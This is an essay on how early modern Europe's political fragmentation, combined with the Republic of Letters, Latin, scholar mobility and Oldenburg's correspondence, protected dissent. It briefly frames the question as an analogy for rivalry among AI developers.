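# Political fragmentation, the Republic of Letters and pluralism among AI powers

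## The argument that divided states need connected scholars

Between about 1500 and 1800, nobody ruled all of Europe. Edward Gibbon, the English historian of the Roman Empire, counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and a variety of smaller independent states in the Europe of his day. This is political fragmentation, the division of a region among independent states, none of which can command the others. Many historians think it protected dissent, meaning holding or expressing ideas that the local religious or political authorities condemn. A philosopher in trouble with one king could cross into another's territory, and a printer in a Protestant town might well print a book that Rome had banned.

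Several of the writers who praised Europe's divisions thought the divisions worked only in combination with links between the states, which shared a learned language, a book trade and a heavy traffic of letters. This half of the argument is less familiar. A refuge, a state where people can hold or publish an idea that other states condemn, is of limited use if nobody can reach it or if nothing written there gets out. Integration means the links between states taken together, and a channel is any single means by which an idea gets from a refuge to people in other states, such as a smuggled book or a travelling student. The same question arises with AI today, since a handful of rival states and companies build the most capable systems, and having several rivals does not automatically give the world several points of view.

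### The Republic of Letters

Scholars of the period called the community that relied on these channels the Republic of Letters, or *respublica litteraria*. It was an informal community of European scholars, founded by no ruler, that lasted from roughly 1500 to 1800. Its members knew one another through correspondence, publications and visits. The phrase goes back to the late Middle Ages, and by the eighteenth century the community had grown to include people with mechanical and technical knowledge.

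Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University who won a Nobel prize in 2025, has done more than anyone to put this community at the centre of the argument about fragmentation. Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, describes it as a virtual network that acted as a clearinghouse for scholarly work and a means of judging it. Many of its members were physicians, tutors, professors or court mathematicians, but the chemist Robert Boyle was one of the richest men in England, and Antonie van Leeuwenhoek was a Dutch draper who described what he saw through his microscopes in Dutch. He sent his findings to the Royal Society, a scientific association in London, which published many of his letters and elected him a fellow in 1680. Mokyr (2018), in *Peer Vries's Great Divergence*, estimates that the networked elite whose beliefs mattered consisted of a few thousand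 men and a few women.

Members worked mostly for reputation. Nobody could sell the discovery of a comet or the proof of a theorem, but a scholar who persuaded his peers of its merit gained standing, which brought university posts and places at court. Credit went to whoever announced a finding first. This discouraged secrecy, but it also led to ugly quarrels, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus.

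The other rule was that anyone could attack anything. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who edited a journal called *Nouvelles de la République des Lettres*, wrote that in this commonwealth "an innocent war is waged against anyone whatever", including friends and fathers. Scholars across Europe took part in judging ideas. When the English physician William Harvey announced that blood circulates, the schools of Europe first condemned the idea almost in unison, then accepted it over some decades. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr (2005) calls the Republic "a market, not an identity". Members did not have to give up their loyalty to a king or a church to take part.

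### From Hume to Baechler

David Hume set out the argument in his 1742 essay on the rise and progress of the arts and sciences. He wrote that small states favour learning by stopping "the progress of authority as well as that of power". The authority he meant was intellectual. A celebrated teacher can damage free inquiry as much as a king can, because people stop checking what he tells them, and a border gives scholars on the other side a reason to check.

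But Hume limited his argument to neighbouring states that "have a great intercourse of arts and commerce". Such states constantly see each other's work, and their mutual jealousy makes them examine it carefully. An opinion that has swept one country then meets different prejudices in the next and stalls. Without that contact, they would have no foreign work to examine. Hume contrasted these states with China. Mokyr recounts that Hume respected Chinese learning but thought it moved slowly because one teacher's authority spread so easily across the empire.

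In this passage, Hume argues that borders slow the spread of received opinion while commerce supplies foreign critics, and he mentions neither refugees nor censors. If states have too little connection, nobody hears the criticism, but if they have a great deal, a single reputation could presumably cross every border, which is roughly what he thought had happened in China.

Immanuel Kant argued in 1784 that competition between states gives rulers a reason to leave people alone. States are so closely connected, he wrote, that none can let its internal civilisation slacken without losing power relative to the rest. A ruler who restricts what citizens may do hurts trade, which weakens the state abroad. Rulers therefore lift restrictions one after another, including those on religion, out of self-interest, even if they care nothing for enlightenment. Kant's version is the least helpful on whether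 divided states need connected scholars, because the connections he describes are military rivalry and trade, and he leaves scholars out of the argument.

Gibbon makes both halves of the argument in one sentence of his history of Rome, published between 1776 and 1788. He wrote that Europe's division into independent states was good for liberty, and he described those states as "connected, however, with each other, by the general resemblance of religion, language, and manners". Gibbon observed that once one man ruled the Roman Empire, the world became a secure and dreary prison for that man's enemies, whereas the victim of a modern tyrant could expect to find a safe refuge elsewhere, a new fortune to match his merit and the freedom to complain. The shared language and manners make this plausible, since an exile who cannot talk to anyone in his new home is unlikely to make a fortune there or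 have his complaints heard.

Gibbon understated the harms of political fragmentation. He described the wars of modern Europe as "temperate and undecisive contests", but Mokyr points out that this is hardly true of the French wars of religion or the Thirty Years War.

Two twentieth-century writers turned these remarks into something closer to a theory. In a 1981 book on the rise of Europe, Eric Jones called the arrangement the "states system" and compared it to competition among firms. Rulers needed taxpayers and skilled subjects, who could leave, so they usually taxed with some restraint and treated talented people with respect. Mokyr is not fully persuaded, because Britain's economy was among the most successful and also among the most heavily taxed, and governments did not consistently hold on to their most creative citizens. He thinks fragmentation mattered because no power was strong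 enough to force its orthodoxy on everyone.

According to Mokyr, Jean Baechler argued that fragmentation helps when it occurs inside a region that is intellectually and culturally cohesive. In a world of small isolated islands, each discovery would benefit only the few people on its own island, so it would seldom be worth the effort, and each island would have to repeat discoveries already made on others. In a single empire, there would be too little competition. The best arrangement lies between these extremes, where the market for ideas is "much larger than the unit of control".

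### Mokyr's mechanism

Mokyr uses "the market for ideas" to mean thinkers' competition to persuade one another and win reputation and patronage. His explanation of why this market worked in Europe begins with the people who wanted to shut it down.

To suppress an idea across a continent, every authority has to act against the same thinker at about the same time. Europe's authorities could not manage this, which Mokyr calls a coordination failure. He does not think any country was unusually tolerant. Even in the Netherlands, often the destination of refugees, the Calvinist theologian Gisbertus Voetius got the University of Utrecht to condemn the work of Descartes. Descartes and others escaped suppression because states were rarely intolerant of the same things in the same years. The Catholic Church might once have imposed some unity, but the Reformation took half the continent out of its reach,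 and Catholics were themselves divided. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, his main Catholic allies, and denounced as a heretic the cardinal who was leading the Catholic revival in England. Power was also divided within states, among provincial estates, local courts, universities and guilds. Mokyr treats Spain, where church and crown worked closely together, as the main exception.

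Thinkers could escape persecution by moving to another state. In 1723 the king of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff forty-eight hours to leave his realm or hang, after Wolff's colleagues at the University of Halle had complained about his views. Wolff got out in time, found a post in Marburg, and returned to Halle in 1740 at the invitation of the next king. Authors could also stay where they were and send their manuscripts abroad. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr gives the example of Galileo, whose banned writings were smuggled out of Italy and printed in Protestant cities, the *Dialogo* in Strasbourg in 1635 and the *Discorsi* in Leiden in 1638. When the public hangman in Paris burned one of Bayle's books, Bayle was safe in Rotterdam and the burning publicized the book. But his brother Jacob was still in France and died in prison, reputedly because the authorities could not get at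 Pierre.

A book on astronomy takes years to write whether ten people read it or ten thousand, so a larger readership makes the effort more worthwhile. Mokyr illustrates this with Matthew Boulton, who told James Watt in 1769 that making Watt's steam engine for three counties was not worth his while, but that making it for all the world was. If fragmentation had divided Europe's readers by country, each author would have had a similarly small audience, but the Republic of Letters kept those readers together.

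Finally, patrons bid against each other. Princes wanted famous scholars at court for advice, medical care, help with artillery, and prestige. A scholar's reputation depended on his peers across Europe, so a prince could not easily create or destroy it. By 1666 the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani was well enough known to receive lucrative offers from Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland. His own ruler, the Grand Duke of Tuscany, then made a counteroffer and appointed him court mathematician.

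Together, these steps increase the rewards a new idea can bring its author and reduce the harm the author is likely to suffer for it. Mokyr thinks Europeans faced better odds than other people, not that they were more creative. The odds improved further because rulers learned that suppression was futile and mostly gave it up.

That last step makes the theory hard to test, as Mokyr acknowledges. If the option of leaving was enough to restrain the authorities, the places where the mechanism worked best would produce no refugees. He has collected data on how often 1,185 scholars and other creative people moved, but much of the support comes from individual lives, which should be read with some caution. A section of the 2005 paper headed "Ten successful rebels" includes the logician Petrus Ramus, who died in the St Bartholomew's massacre of 1572, and the friar Tommaso Campanella, who spent twenty-seven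 years in a Neapolitan jail and wrote seven books there. Mokyr regards the burning of Giordano Bruno in Rome and of Miguel Servetus in Geneva as exceptions, and adds that the victims had been careless. He may be right, but a survey of famous rebels will always overstate how often rebels succeeded, because those whom the authorities silenced early did not become famous.

Mokyr argues in his VoxEU column that Europe's later economic transformation required the intellectual unity of the Republic of Letters as well as political fragmentation. The Indian subcontinent and the Middle East were politically divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so, yet none of them went through a comparable transformation. He proposes that they lacked the intellectual unity that gave each European innovator a continental market. This comparison is only suggestive. The column does not show that the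 other regions lacked a shared learned culture, and for the Middle East that claim would need good evidence, given how widely scholars there used Arabic. The comparison also concerns economic growth, which is a quite different outcome from the survival of dissent.

### Two claims and an illustration

"Fragmentation needs integration" has a strong and a weak version, which tend to be conflated in the literature. The strong version is that dissent would not have survived without channels. The weak version is that it would have survived locally but had little influence.

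The strong claim is more plausible than it looks, because most exiled scholars made their living from a reputation that books and letters had already carried abroad. After Rotterdam took away Bayle's teaching chair in 1693, the fame of his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* helped him go on living there in peace. Places that sheltered exiles could also turn against them. Bernardino Ochino, an Italian preacher who offended both Catholics and Protestants, found shelter in England until the Catholic Mary Tudor took the throne, then in Zurich until the city expelled him, then in Poland until it banished him as well. An idea was therefore more likely to survive if it had readers in several countries, since a single new ruler could wipe out an idea confined to one.

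The best example for the weak claim comes from outside Europe. Song Yingxing, a seventeenth-century Chinese scholar, wrote a large work on crafts and techniques that brought together natural philosophy and practical knowledge, much as Francis Bacon was trying to do in England. According to Mokyr, the book was published twice, in about fifty copies. Nobody reprinted it under the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, and it had almost no effect on Chinese thought. Song was marginal rather than persecuted, so his is a case of neglect more than of dissent. Even so, it shows that a book can survive without having much influence. It also gives the strong claim some unexpected support, because the work's modern revival depended on a copy found abroad, in Japan.

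A small calculation with invented numbers helps distinguish the two claims. Suppose there are ten states, and each independently permits a given idea with probability 0.2. A reader in one of them has access to the idea if her own state permits it. If it does not, she depends on the other nine, and the idea has a 0.5 probability of reaching her from each one that permits it.

The idea then reaches her from any one foreign state with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and fails to with probability 0.9. She goes without it only if her own state bans it (probability 0.8) and it reaches her from none of the other nine (probability 0.9^9, or about 0.39). Her chance of access is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.39, or about 0.69. With three states, only two are foreign, and her chance drops to 1 − 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.35. In general, with *n* states, a probability *p* that each permits the idea and a probability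 *q* that it reaches her from a foreign state that permits it, her chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *pq*)^(*n* − 1).

| Situation | Chance that at least one state permits the idea | Chance that the reader has access |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states, channels open | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Three states, channels open | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Ten states, no channels | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Three states, no channels | 0.49 | 0.20 |
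| Any number of states, perfectly correlated suppression | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The row for ten states without channels illustrates the weak claim. At least one state almost certainly permits the idea, but the reader is no more likely to get it than if hers were the only state. Her chance is also 0.2 when suppression is perfectly correlated, meaning that all the states permit the idea or all of them ban it. The channels are then open, but they carry nothing she could not get at home.

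More states and better channels can also partly substitute for each other. Ten states with poor channels, where an idea gets through one time in ten, give the reader a chance of 0.33, slightly less than three states with good channels. Even partial coordination does harm. If the authorities act as one on half of all ideas and independently on the rest, her chance with ten states and good channels falls from 0.69 to about 0.45.

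The most worrying assumption is that rulers decide independently what to permit. Ochino's career suggests that some ideas offended nearly everybody, and a common religion and common manners, which Gibbon counted among Europe's blessings, would tend to make rulers condemn the same things. The calculation also fixes the chance of permission at 0.2, while Mokyr thinks rulers became more permissive once they saw that bans did not work. It also ignores time, so it leaves out the danger that an isolated refuge turns hostile, which is the main reason for believing the strong claim.

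### Objections to the mechanism

Mokyr gave the argument its fullest statement in a 2016 book, *A Culture of Growth*. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson criticized its central metaphor, the "market for ideas", a phrase he noted appears in the book more than sixty times. He objected that most ideas are not property that anyone owns or sells, that people who argue with each other are not making contracts, and that competition alone does not make a market, since athletes also compete. Mokyr (2021), in *Institutions, ideas and economic change*, answered that much of the economic analysis of markets still applies, even though no price clears this one. He had already conceded most of Hodgson's point in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth* (Mokyr 2007), which calls the market a useful metaphor but lists its defects, including that prices are poorly defined and that the "buyers"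 of an idea rarely pay the person who had it.

The explanation of how dissent survives depends little on the market metaphor, because authorities can fail to coordinate and a book can cross a border without a market. The metaphor matters more in the later steps, where audience and patronage are supposed to reward new ideas. Viviani's competing offers look enough like bidding to justify it there.

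Hodgson's other objection to the metaphor is more fundamental. No one can check more than a small part of what a large society knows, so people have to trust institutions to do it for them, and he doubted that a loose network of correspondents had enough organised authority to establish modern science. Mokyr had already granted that every system of knowledge needs some authority, while insisting that no belief should be beyond challenge. This is still a real problem for the weak claim, because a condemned idea that reaches foreign readers can influence them only if they have some way of telling it apart from the other odd ideas that arrive by the same post.

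Hodgson also thought that Mokyr relied too heavily on a few extraordinary individuals, especially Bacon and Newton, and too little on the upheavals that produced them. Bacon grew up in the aftermath of the English Reformation, and Newton was born in a century of civil war and invasion. Mokyr replied that such people were rarely indispensable, though they may have sped things up and given them a direction. Hodgson accepts that rival states gave dissidents somewhere to go. But if conflict between states also pushed people into new ways of thinking, then Europe's record owes something to the dissent that division created, as well as to the refuge it offered.

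The historian Peer Vries reached a similar idea in a different way. In *A Market for Ideas?*, Vries (2017) is willing to accept that Europe developed such a market, and agrees that its mixture of political division and intellectual integration left little chance of suppressing ideas. He mainly doubts that this market led to industrial innovation, which is a separate and still disputed question. But he would look further back for the origins of dissent. Western tradition combined Christian, Jewish and Greco-Roman elements that never fitted together well, and the medieval synthesis of Christian belief with Aristotle was uneasy. Europeans then had to absorb the Reformation, the voyages of discovery and the telescope in quick succession. Vries would also give more weight than Mokyr does to the violence of the period, which drove people to look for peaceful and reasonable ways to settle disagreements.

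Mokyr (2017), in *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought*, goes some way towards this position in reply to a different critic. He allows that much of what he describes may have had medieval roots, but maintains that these produced results only in the competitive setting that matured after 1500. If Vries is right, comparisons between Europe and other divided regions are harder to interpret, because the regions may have differed in how much dissent they generated as well as in how well they protected it.

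In *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, a largely admiring essay in Engelsberg Ideas, the historian David Wootton complains that Mokyr never quite explains why Europe stayed divided or why it acquired a republic of letters. Wootton himself attributes the republic to alphabetic printing. China had paper, printing and movable type, but an alphabet made printing far more efficient and literacy far easier to acquire, so identical texts could circulate in large numbers.

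Mokyr gives more than one explanation for the connections among Europe's scholars. In the essay on Vries's work, he calls the Republic of Letters the unintended by-product of competition among courts, aristocrats and universities for the best minds. Elsewhere he traces Europe's intellectual unity, later transformed by print and the post, to the medieval Church and Latin. These accounts are compatible, but they have different consequences. If competition for talent creates scholarly networks by itself, any set of rival powers should eventually develop the connections that dissent depends on. If the connections came instead from a common church, a common language and a new technology, Europe's rulers inherited them, and rival powers in other centuries may not have them.

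## Latin and the movement of scholars

Latin was probably the most useful thing Europe's scholars inherited from the medieval Church. By 1500 it was nobody's mother tongue, but universities from Portugal to Poland taught in it, and anyone who had learned it at school could follow a lecture, defend a thesis or write to a stranger in any of those places. There were dozens of spoken languages, known as vernaculars, and most still lacked a settled grammar and spelling.

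The historian Dirk van Miert, in *Intellectual and Academic Networks 1450–1800*, gives the example of Alcañiz, a small town in Aragon whose Latin school taught the poet Pedro Ruiz de Moros. He studied in Bologna and later became a legal adviser to the king of Poland. Latin was presumably the only language he needed to get started in either place. Late in the thirteenth century, the Church granted universities the *licentia ubique docendi*, which gave a doctor of one university the right to teach at any other. That right would have been of little use if each university had lectured in the local vernacular.

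Latin also helped printers and patrons. Printers could sell a Latin book to buyers from much of Europe at the Frankfurt fair. A prince who wanted a famous foreigner at his university could ask his own physicians and secretaries to read the man's work. *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities* (2024), by de la Croix, Docquier and colleagues, reports that the duke of Tuscany offered the German professor Leonhart Fuchs 600 gold coins to teach at Pisa.

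### How scholars chose universities

These economists wanted to know whether such offers were curiosities or signs of a working market for professors. They collected the names of 47,897 people who taught at 198 universities and similar institutions between 1000 and 1800, using lists of professors, histories of individual universities and biographical dictionaries. Many of these people are obscure, which makes it possible to check whether famous scholars behaved differently from the rest. De la Croix and colleagues estimate that they have found about 36% of everyone who taught. That figure is rough because they calculated the total by treating Heidelberg as a typical university and scaling up.

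Each scholar also has a score for ability, though it is closer to a measure of present-day fame. The score combines five indicators: the length of the person's longest Wikipedia article, the number of languages with a Wikipedia article on them, and three counts from the library catalogue WorldCat (works by or about the person, languages of publication, and library holdings). Someone who appears in neither source scores zero, and the most famous score about ten. A university's notability in a given year depends on the five highest-scoring scholars who had worked there in the previous 25 years and had since finished their careers. A newcomer's own fame therefore cannot raise the notability of the university he was choosing.

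For the main estimates they kept 33,301 scholars whose birthplaces they knew and 138 universities with decent records. In their model, each scholar compares all the universities open when his career began, 86 on average. The value *V* of a university to him is

*V* = *aQ* + *bqQ* − *cd* + *eqd* + other terms

where *Q* is the university's notability, *q* is his ability and *d* is the logarithm of the cost of travelling there from his birthplace. The other terms are a constant for each university and a measure of whether its city governed itself. The probability that he picks a particular university is exp(*V*) for that university divided by the sum of exp(*V*) over all those open to him.

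| Effect | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (*c*) | Scholars avoid universities far from their birthplace | 1.877 |
| Agglomeration (*a*) | Scholars in general prefer notable universities | 0.121 |
| Sorting (*b*) | Abler scholars care more about a university's notability | 0.015 per point of ability |
| Selection (*e*) | Distance deters abler scholars less | 0.050 per point of ability |

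Doubling the travel cost to a university multiplies an obscure scholar's (*q* = 0) odds of choosing it over some alternative by 2^(−1.877), or about 0.27. For a scholar at the top of the scale (*q* = 10), the multiplier is 2^(−1.377), or about 0.39, so distance still deters him, but less. A university's notability also attracts him more than twice as strongly (0.271, compared with 0.121 for the obscure scholar).

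So there was a market for scholars, and the best ones responded to it most. But distance mattered far more than it does now, with an estimated effect of nearly 1.9, against around 0.2 in a comparable estimate for present-day researchers. Lodovico Settala, a physician in Milan who taught at nearby Pavia, had offers from the king of Spain, the duke of Bavaria, the duke of Tuscany, Bologna and Venice, but declined them all because he preferred the company of his fourteen children. Only 12% of the scholars taught at more than one university, and their average ability score was more than twice that of the rest. Obscure dissenters, who had no reputation to attract offers, probably found it harder to move.

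De la Croix and colleagues also simulated what universities would have produced if scholars had chosen between them only by distance and local attractions. After the rise of Protestantism, total output with the academic market was about 30% higher than in this simulation, but between 1650 and 1800, when there were many more universities, it was only 10% to 15% higher. These gains disappear without the assumption that good scholars make each other more productive. The study measures output as the summed fame of the professors, which has no particular connection with dissent.

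### Is Latin tested or assumed?

In their abstract, the four economists write that a common language made this market possible, but in their conclusion they write more cautiously that Latin may have helped. The caution is right, because language is not a variable in their model. All the universities belonged to Latin Europe, so the economists could not compare them with otherwise similar universities that did not use Latin. The estimates would look much the same if professors had learned the local language on arrival.

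Other factors could also explain the results. *68,000 European university professors and academicians* (de la Croix, 2024), a set of slides on an enlarged version of the database, lists Latin as one of three supports for the market, along with political fragmentation and the licence to teach anywhere. All three were present together for much of the period, so it is very hard to say what each contributed.

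A better test would add the difference between the language of a scholar's birthplace and the language of the university town. If Latin explained the reach of the market, that difference should have mattered little while universities taught in Latin, and more as they gave it up. The published estimates offer a rough hint. When the economists let the effect of distance vary by period, it was 1.91 for 1450 to 1526 and barely higher, at 1.98, for 1734 to 1800, by which time Latin had lost most of its hold on printing. The effect was much weaker before the Black Death, at about 1.3 to 1.4, although scholars used Latin then just as they did in 1450. The economists suggest as an explanation that national states were weaker in the earlier period and universities fewer. These estimates suggest that the reach of the market depended on a good deal besides language, but they don't show that Latin was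 unimportant, since universities gave it up later than printers did and better roads may have offset its decline.

### Flight, study and employment

The study of universities leaves out why people moved. The argument about dissent depends heavily on whether scholars crossed borders to escape the authorities or to earn more. Mokyr came closer to this question in his preliminary study of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750, which drew on standard biographical reference works. He recorded how often each person moved, whether they died outside the state where they were born, and how far from their birthplace they died.

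| Born | Average number of moves | Died outside state of birth (broad) | Died outside state of birth (narrow) | Average distance from birthplace to place of death (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 4.2 | 45% | 21% | 341 |
| 1500–1550 | 4.8 | 50% | 26% | 265 |
| 1550–1600 | 3.9 | 46% | 22% | 284 |
| 1600–1650 | 3.4 | 24% | 14% | 257 |
| 1650–1700 | 3.3 | 32% | 12% | 305 |
| 1700–1750 | 3.6 | 34% | 16% | 384 |
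| All | 3.7 | 36% | 17% | 317 |

The broad measure counts any death outside the person's own state or city-state, so it includes a Florentine who died in Venice. The narrow measure treats Italy, Germany and Britain as single countries. Mokyr reasonably leans towards the broad measure, because he wants to study the division of Italy and Germany into small states.

Movement peaked among people born between 1500 and 1550, who were active when religious persecution was at its worst, and then declined. Mokyr finds the decline striking because travel was getting easier, which should have increased movement. He attributes it to growing tolerance, because fewer people needed to flee as rulers gave up on suppression.

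This may be true, but the data are a weak test of it. If movement had increased, one could have read that as a sign that refuges were working, so neither result would have counted much against the theory. Mokyr himself says that scholars moved to study, to earn a living or for personal reasons, including the search for religious and intellectual freedom, and that nobody can separate these motives without examining each life. Even that might not be enough. The alchemist and engineer Johann Joachim Becher worked for the elector of Bavaria, the emperor and several lesser princes, and left each time his rivals got the better of him, so it is hard to say whether he was a refugee or was just changing employers.

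The decline may also have causes other than growing tolerance. Van Miert reports that the number of universities rose from 45 to 160 between 1450 and 1650, so many students must have had one closer to home. After the Reformation, Catholic universities restricted their students from attending Protestant ones, so some of the decline may reflect less tolerance. On the broad measure, deaths abroad fell most steeply among people born between 1600 and 1650. Many of them lived through the Thirty Years War, and some were still alive when Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, so they seem unlikely to have been the first generation to benefit from tolerance.

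The regional make-up of the sample also changes. The British and French, who moved less than the Germans, account for a fifth of the first group and more than half of the last, while few of those born after 1600 came from Spain or Portugal. Mokyr's regression allows for some of these regional differences, and people born between 1500 and 1550 still have 1.3 more moves than those born after 1700, so the peak in moves is probably real. Mokyr writes that all three measures show a similar decline, but the average distance between birthplace and place of death was greatest for the last group.

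More than a third of these people died outside the state of their birth, so moving was common. A scholar who had to flee could use the same roads, contacts and language as one looking for a better post.

### Luther's German

Martin Luther, the most successful dissenter of the sixteenth century, wrote his Ninety-five Theses of 1517 in Latin, as was usual, but soon took his quarrel with the Church to the wider public. By 1523, some 89% of his printed works were in German. Perhaps 1% to 2% of Europeans could read Latin, so he could hardly have built a popular movement in it.

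Printers noticed how well Luther's writings sold. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2021), in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, used the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a database of early European printing, to follow more than 350,000 titles published between 1451 and 1600. The vernacular share rose from about 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600. To see how far the Reformation was responsible, they compared vernacular and Latin printing within each of 323 cities. The two had moved in parallel before 1517. Vernacular output then rose by 25% relative to Latin in the following decade, and by more than 50% by the 1560s. Catholic cities more than 100 kilometres from any Protestant one saw the same shift a little later.

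Dissent could therefore spread without Latin. But Luther's success is stronger evidence against the need for Latin than against the need for integration. The Holy Roman Empire contained many territories that more or less shared one language, so a pamphlet banned in one could be brought in from the next. German alone gave him what Baechler thought a divided region needed, an audience much larger than any one political unit. Even German had a limited reach, and Luther's Bible eventually had to be translated into Low German for readers in the north. Beyond the German-speaking lands, reformers produced Bibles in their own vernaculars, and learned readers could presumably follow the dispute through his Latin writings.

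A shared learned language was not enough by itself either. The Middle East had Arabic, and Binzel and colleagues point out that Sanskrit had a similar position in ancient and medieval South Asia. If Mokyr is right that these regions lacked Europe's intellectual unity, something other than language must explain the difference, such as printing, the post or the habits of scholars.

### The slow decline of Latin

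Latin's share of the book market fell long before its readership did. The number of Latin titles held steady after 1517 and grew in the second half of the sixteenth century. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023) report in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* that Latin titles in the Empire outnumbered vernacular ones again towards 1600. This was largely due to a surge in academic dissertations. Linguists date the lasting change from Latin to German to the mid-seventeenth century.

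Second Renaissance's *The Death of Latin?* (2025), a blog post based on 1.6 million editions in the same catalogue, reports that German overtook Latin across Europe in the 1670s. Over the whole period from 1450 to 1700, however, Latin accounted for 31% of editions, German for 21% and French for 15%.

These figures count editions, so a four-page pamphlet counts as much as a treatise, and the catalogue has no figures for print runs. Carting books over long distances was expensive, so printers often reprinted a popular work in another city, and each reprint adds to the total. The counts are good evidence of which languages printers thought would sell, but poor evidence of how many books crossed a border. The kinds of book that stayed in Latin are more relevant to that question. Dissertations and editions of classical authors remained almost entirely in Latin throughout the sixteenth century.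 Most works of science, mathematics and philosophy were in Latin before the Reformation, but a substantial share appeared in the vernacular soon afterwards.

### French and translation

Scholars used other languages while Latin was still in use. Around 1600 the Flemish scholar Justus Lipsius corresponded in Dutch and Latin, and the botanist Carolus Clusius in six languages. About a third of Joseph Scaliger's surviving correspondence is in French, while Isaac Casaubon's is nearly all in Latin. According to Van Miert, French rose in the sixteenth century, English became a language of learning in the later seventeenth, and German did so in the eighteenth. He thinks these changes had no clear effect at first on how international scholarship was.

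French came closest to replacing Latin, and persecution helped it spread. When Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected French Protestants, many of them settled in the Netherlands. According to Bibliopolis, an online history of the book in the Netherlands, the refugees included many publishers, who over the following decades supplied the European market with important books in French. From the Netherlands, they could sell these books uncensored.

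French was a less neutral common language than Latin. A Parisian could write it without effort, while a Swede or a Pole had to learn it, and it was also the language of the most powerful king on the continent. Latin was a second language for everyone, so all scholars started with roughly the same handicap.

Works in vernacular languages reached scholars abroad through translation, and for a long time much of it was into Latin. The Strasbourg edition of Galileo's *Dialogo* was a Latin translation from the Italian, and Leeuwenhoek relied on others to translate his letters. Translation took time and money, and someone abroad first had to decide that a book was worth translating. A condemned book by an unknown author was less likely to be chosen than one by a famous author. By the eighteenth century the learned world was becoming more national in other ways too, as student numbers fell and more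 students studied near home.

### Who was left out

Latin made foreign ideas more likely to reach learned readers but helped almost no one else. Merchants and craftsmen could often read, but only in their own language. Girls were seldom taught Latin, and universities admitted almost no women. De la Croix found only 120 women among roughly 68,000 professors and members of academies. A few other women took part by letter, such as Anna Maria van Schurman of Utrecht, who had learned Latin.

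Latin also kept people from writing. Binzel and colleagues looked up the family backgrounds of 246 prolific authors, leaving out Luther so that his works would not dominate the results. Authors from humble families wrote 15% of this group's vernacular works before the Reformation and 53% afterwards. Their share of the Latin works also rose, from 16% to 42%, so language cannot have been the only barrier that fell. Some of these authors must have learned Latin and found readers for the first time because the Reformation had opened up the book trade.

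Yet a small readership could protect an author. Rulers generally had less to fear from a heresy that only the learned could read, which helps explain why Spinoza, who wrote in Latin, was reluctant to be published in Dutch. Latin carried ideas further across Europe than any other language, but part of its appeal to cautious dissenters was that most people could not read it.

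## Henry Oldenburg's letters and the first learned journals

Latin allowed a scholar in Danzig to write to London, and from 1662 until his death in 1677 the person who wrote back was usually Henry Oldenburg, a schoolmaster's son from the German city of Bremen. He had studied theology, tutored rich young Englishmen and gone to England in 1653 as Bremen's envoy to Oliver Cromwell. The Royal Society's first charter named him one of its two secretaries, and the other left the work to him. He made no discoveries of his own, but Marie Boas Hall (1965), in *Oldenburg and the art of Scientific Communication*, credits him with inventing the professions of scientific administrator and scientific journalist.

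Van Miert puts Oldenburg's correspondence at 3,176 letters. Cabinet's *Oldenburg's correspondence*, a commentary on an Oxford map of these letters, reports that the number of surviving letters grew sixfold in the five years after a new charter in 1663 allowed the Royal Society to correspond through its secretary. His contacts stretched from Stockholm to Seville and Aleppo. Paris accounts for 186 letters, Danzig for 61 and Hamburg for 41, and most other places for only a few. Oldenburg wrote in Latin, German, English and French. He apparently knew none of the local languages of his contacts in Spain, Portugal and eastern Europe, so he presumably wrote to them in Latin or French.

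### Answering the post

Henry Oldenburg often wrote "I fear to miss the post" in his letters. According to Shells and Pebbles' *Henry Oldenburg's Fear of the Post* (2021), he claimed never to have opened a letter without a pen in his hand to answer it. Strangers in other countries had no obligation to keep writing, so a correspondence lasted only while both sides thought it worth the trouble. In return for their letters, Oldenburg offered people prompt answers, news of other people's work and carefully measured flattery. He greeted Queen Christina of Sweden with more than a dozen of her titles, but his friend Samuel Hartlib with just "Good Sir". He almost always got a reply, even from the haughtiest correspondents.

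In about 1668 Oldenburg described his job in writing. The secretary attended every meeting, took the minutes, checked each entry in the Society's books, chased members for work they had promised and corresponded with at least thirty people. He ended by asking whether such a person ought to be left without help. The Society began to pay him £40 a year that April, and he acquired a copyist around then. A. Rupert Hall (1974), in *Oldenburg, Henry*, estimates that he received and answered six or seven letters a week, some long and difficult.

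### Newton's letter on light

In January 1672 Oldenburg wrote to Isaac Newton, then a little-known professor in Cambridge, about the reflecting telescope Newton had built. To stop foreigners from claiming the invention, the Royal Society had Oldenburg send a description of it to Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch scholar then working in Paris. Once Huygens had a dated account, neither he nor anyone near him could plausibly claim to have thought of it first.

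On 6 February Newton sent Oldenburg his theory that white light is a mixture of rays that a prism bends by different amounts. The Society heard the letter at its meeting two days later, ordered a copy for the register book, where it kept important contributions, and asked three members, including Robert Hooke, to examine it. On 19 February Oldenburg published the letter in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the monthly journal he had founded. *Newton shows the light*, a commentary on the paper, notes that the same issue contained a traveller's description of eastern India and an essay on music.

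The printed letter soon reached readers abroad. Ignace-Gaston Pardies, a Jesuit in Paris, sent objections in Latin, and Oldenburg passed them to Newton and printed them with his replies. English Jesuits in Liège later attacked the theory too. The secretary of a society in Protestant London was publishing Catholic priests' criticisms of a Protestant professor, which is close to what Hume hoped neighbouring states would do for one another. Newton did not enjoy the criticism, and by 1676 he was complaining to Oldenburg that he had made himself a slave to philosophy. He did not publish his book on optics until 1704.

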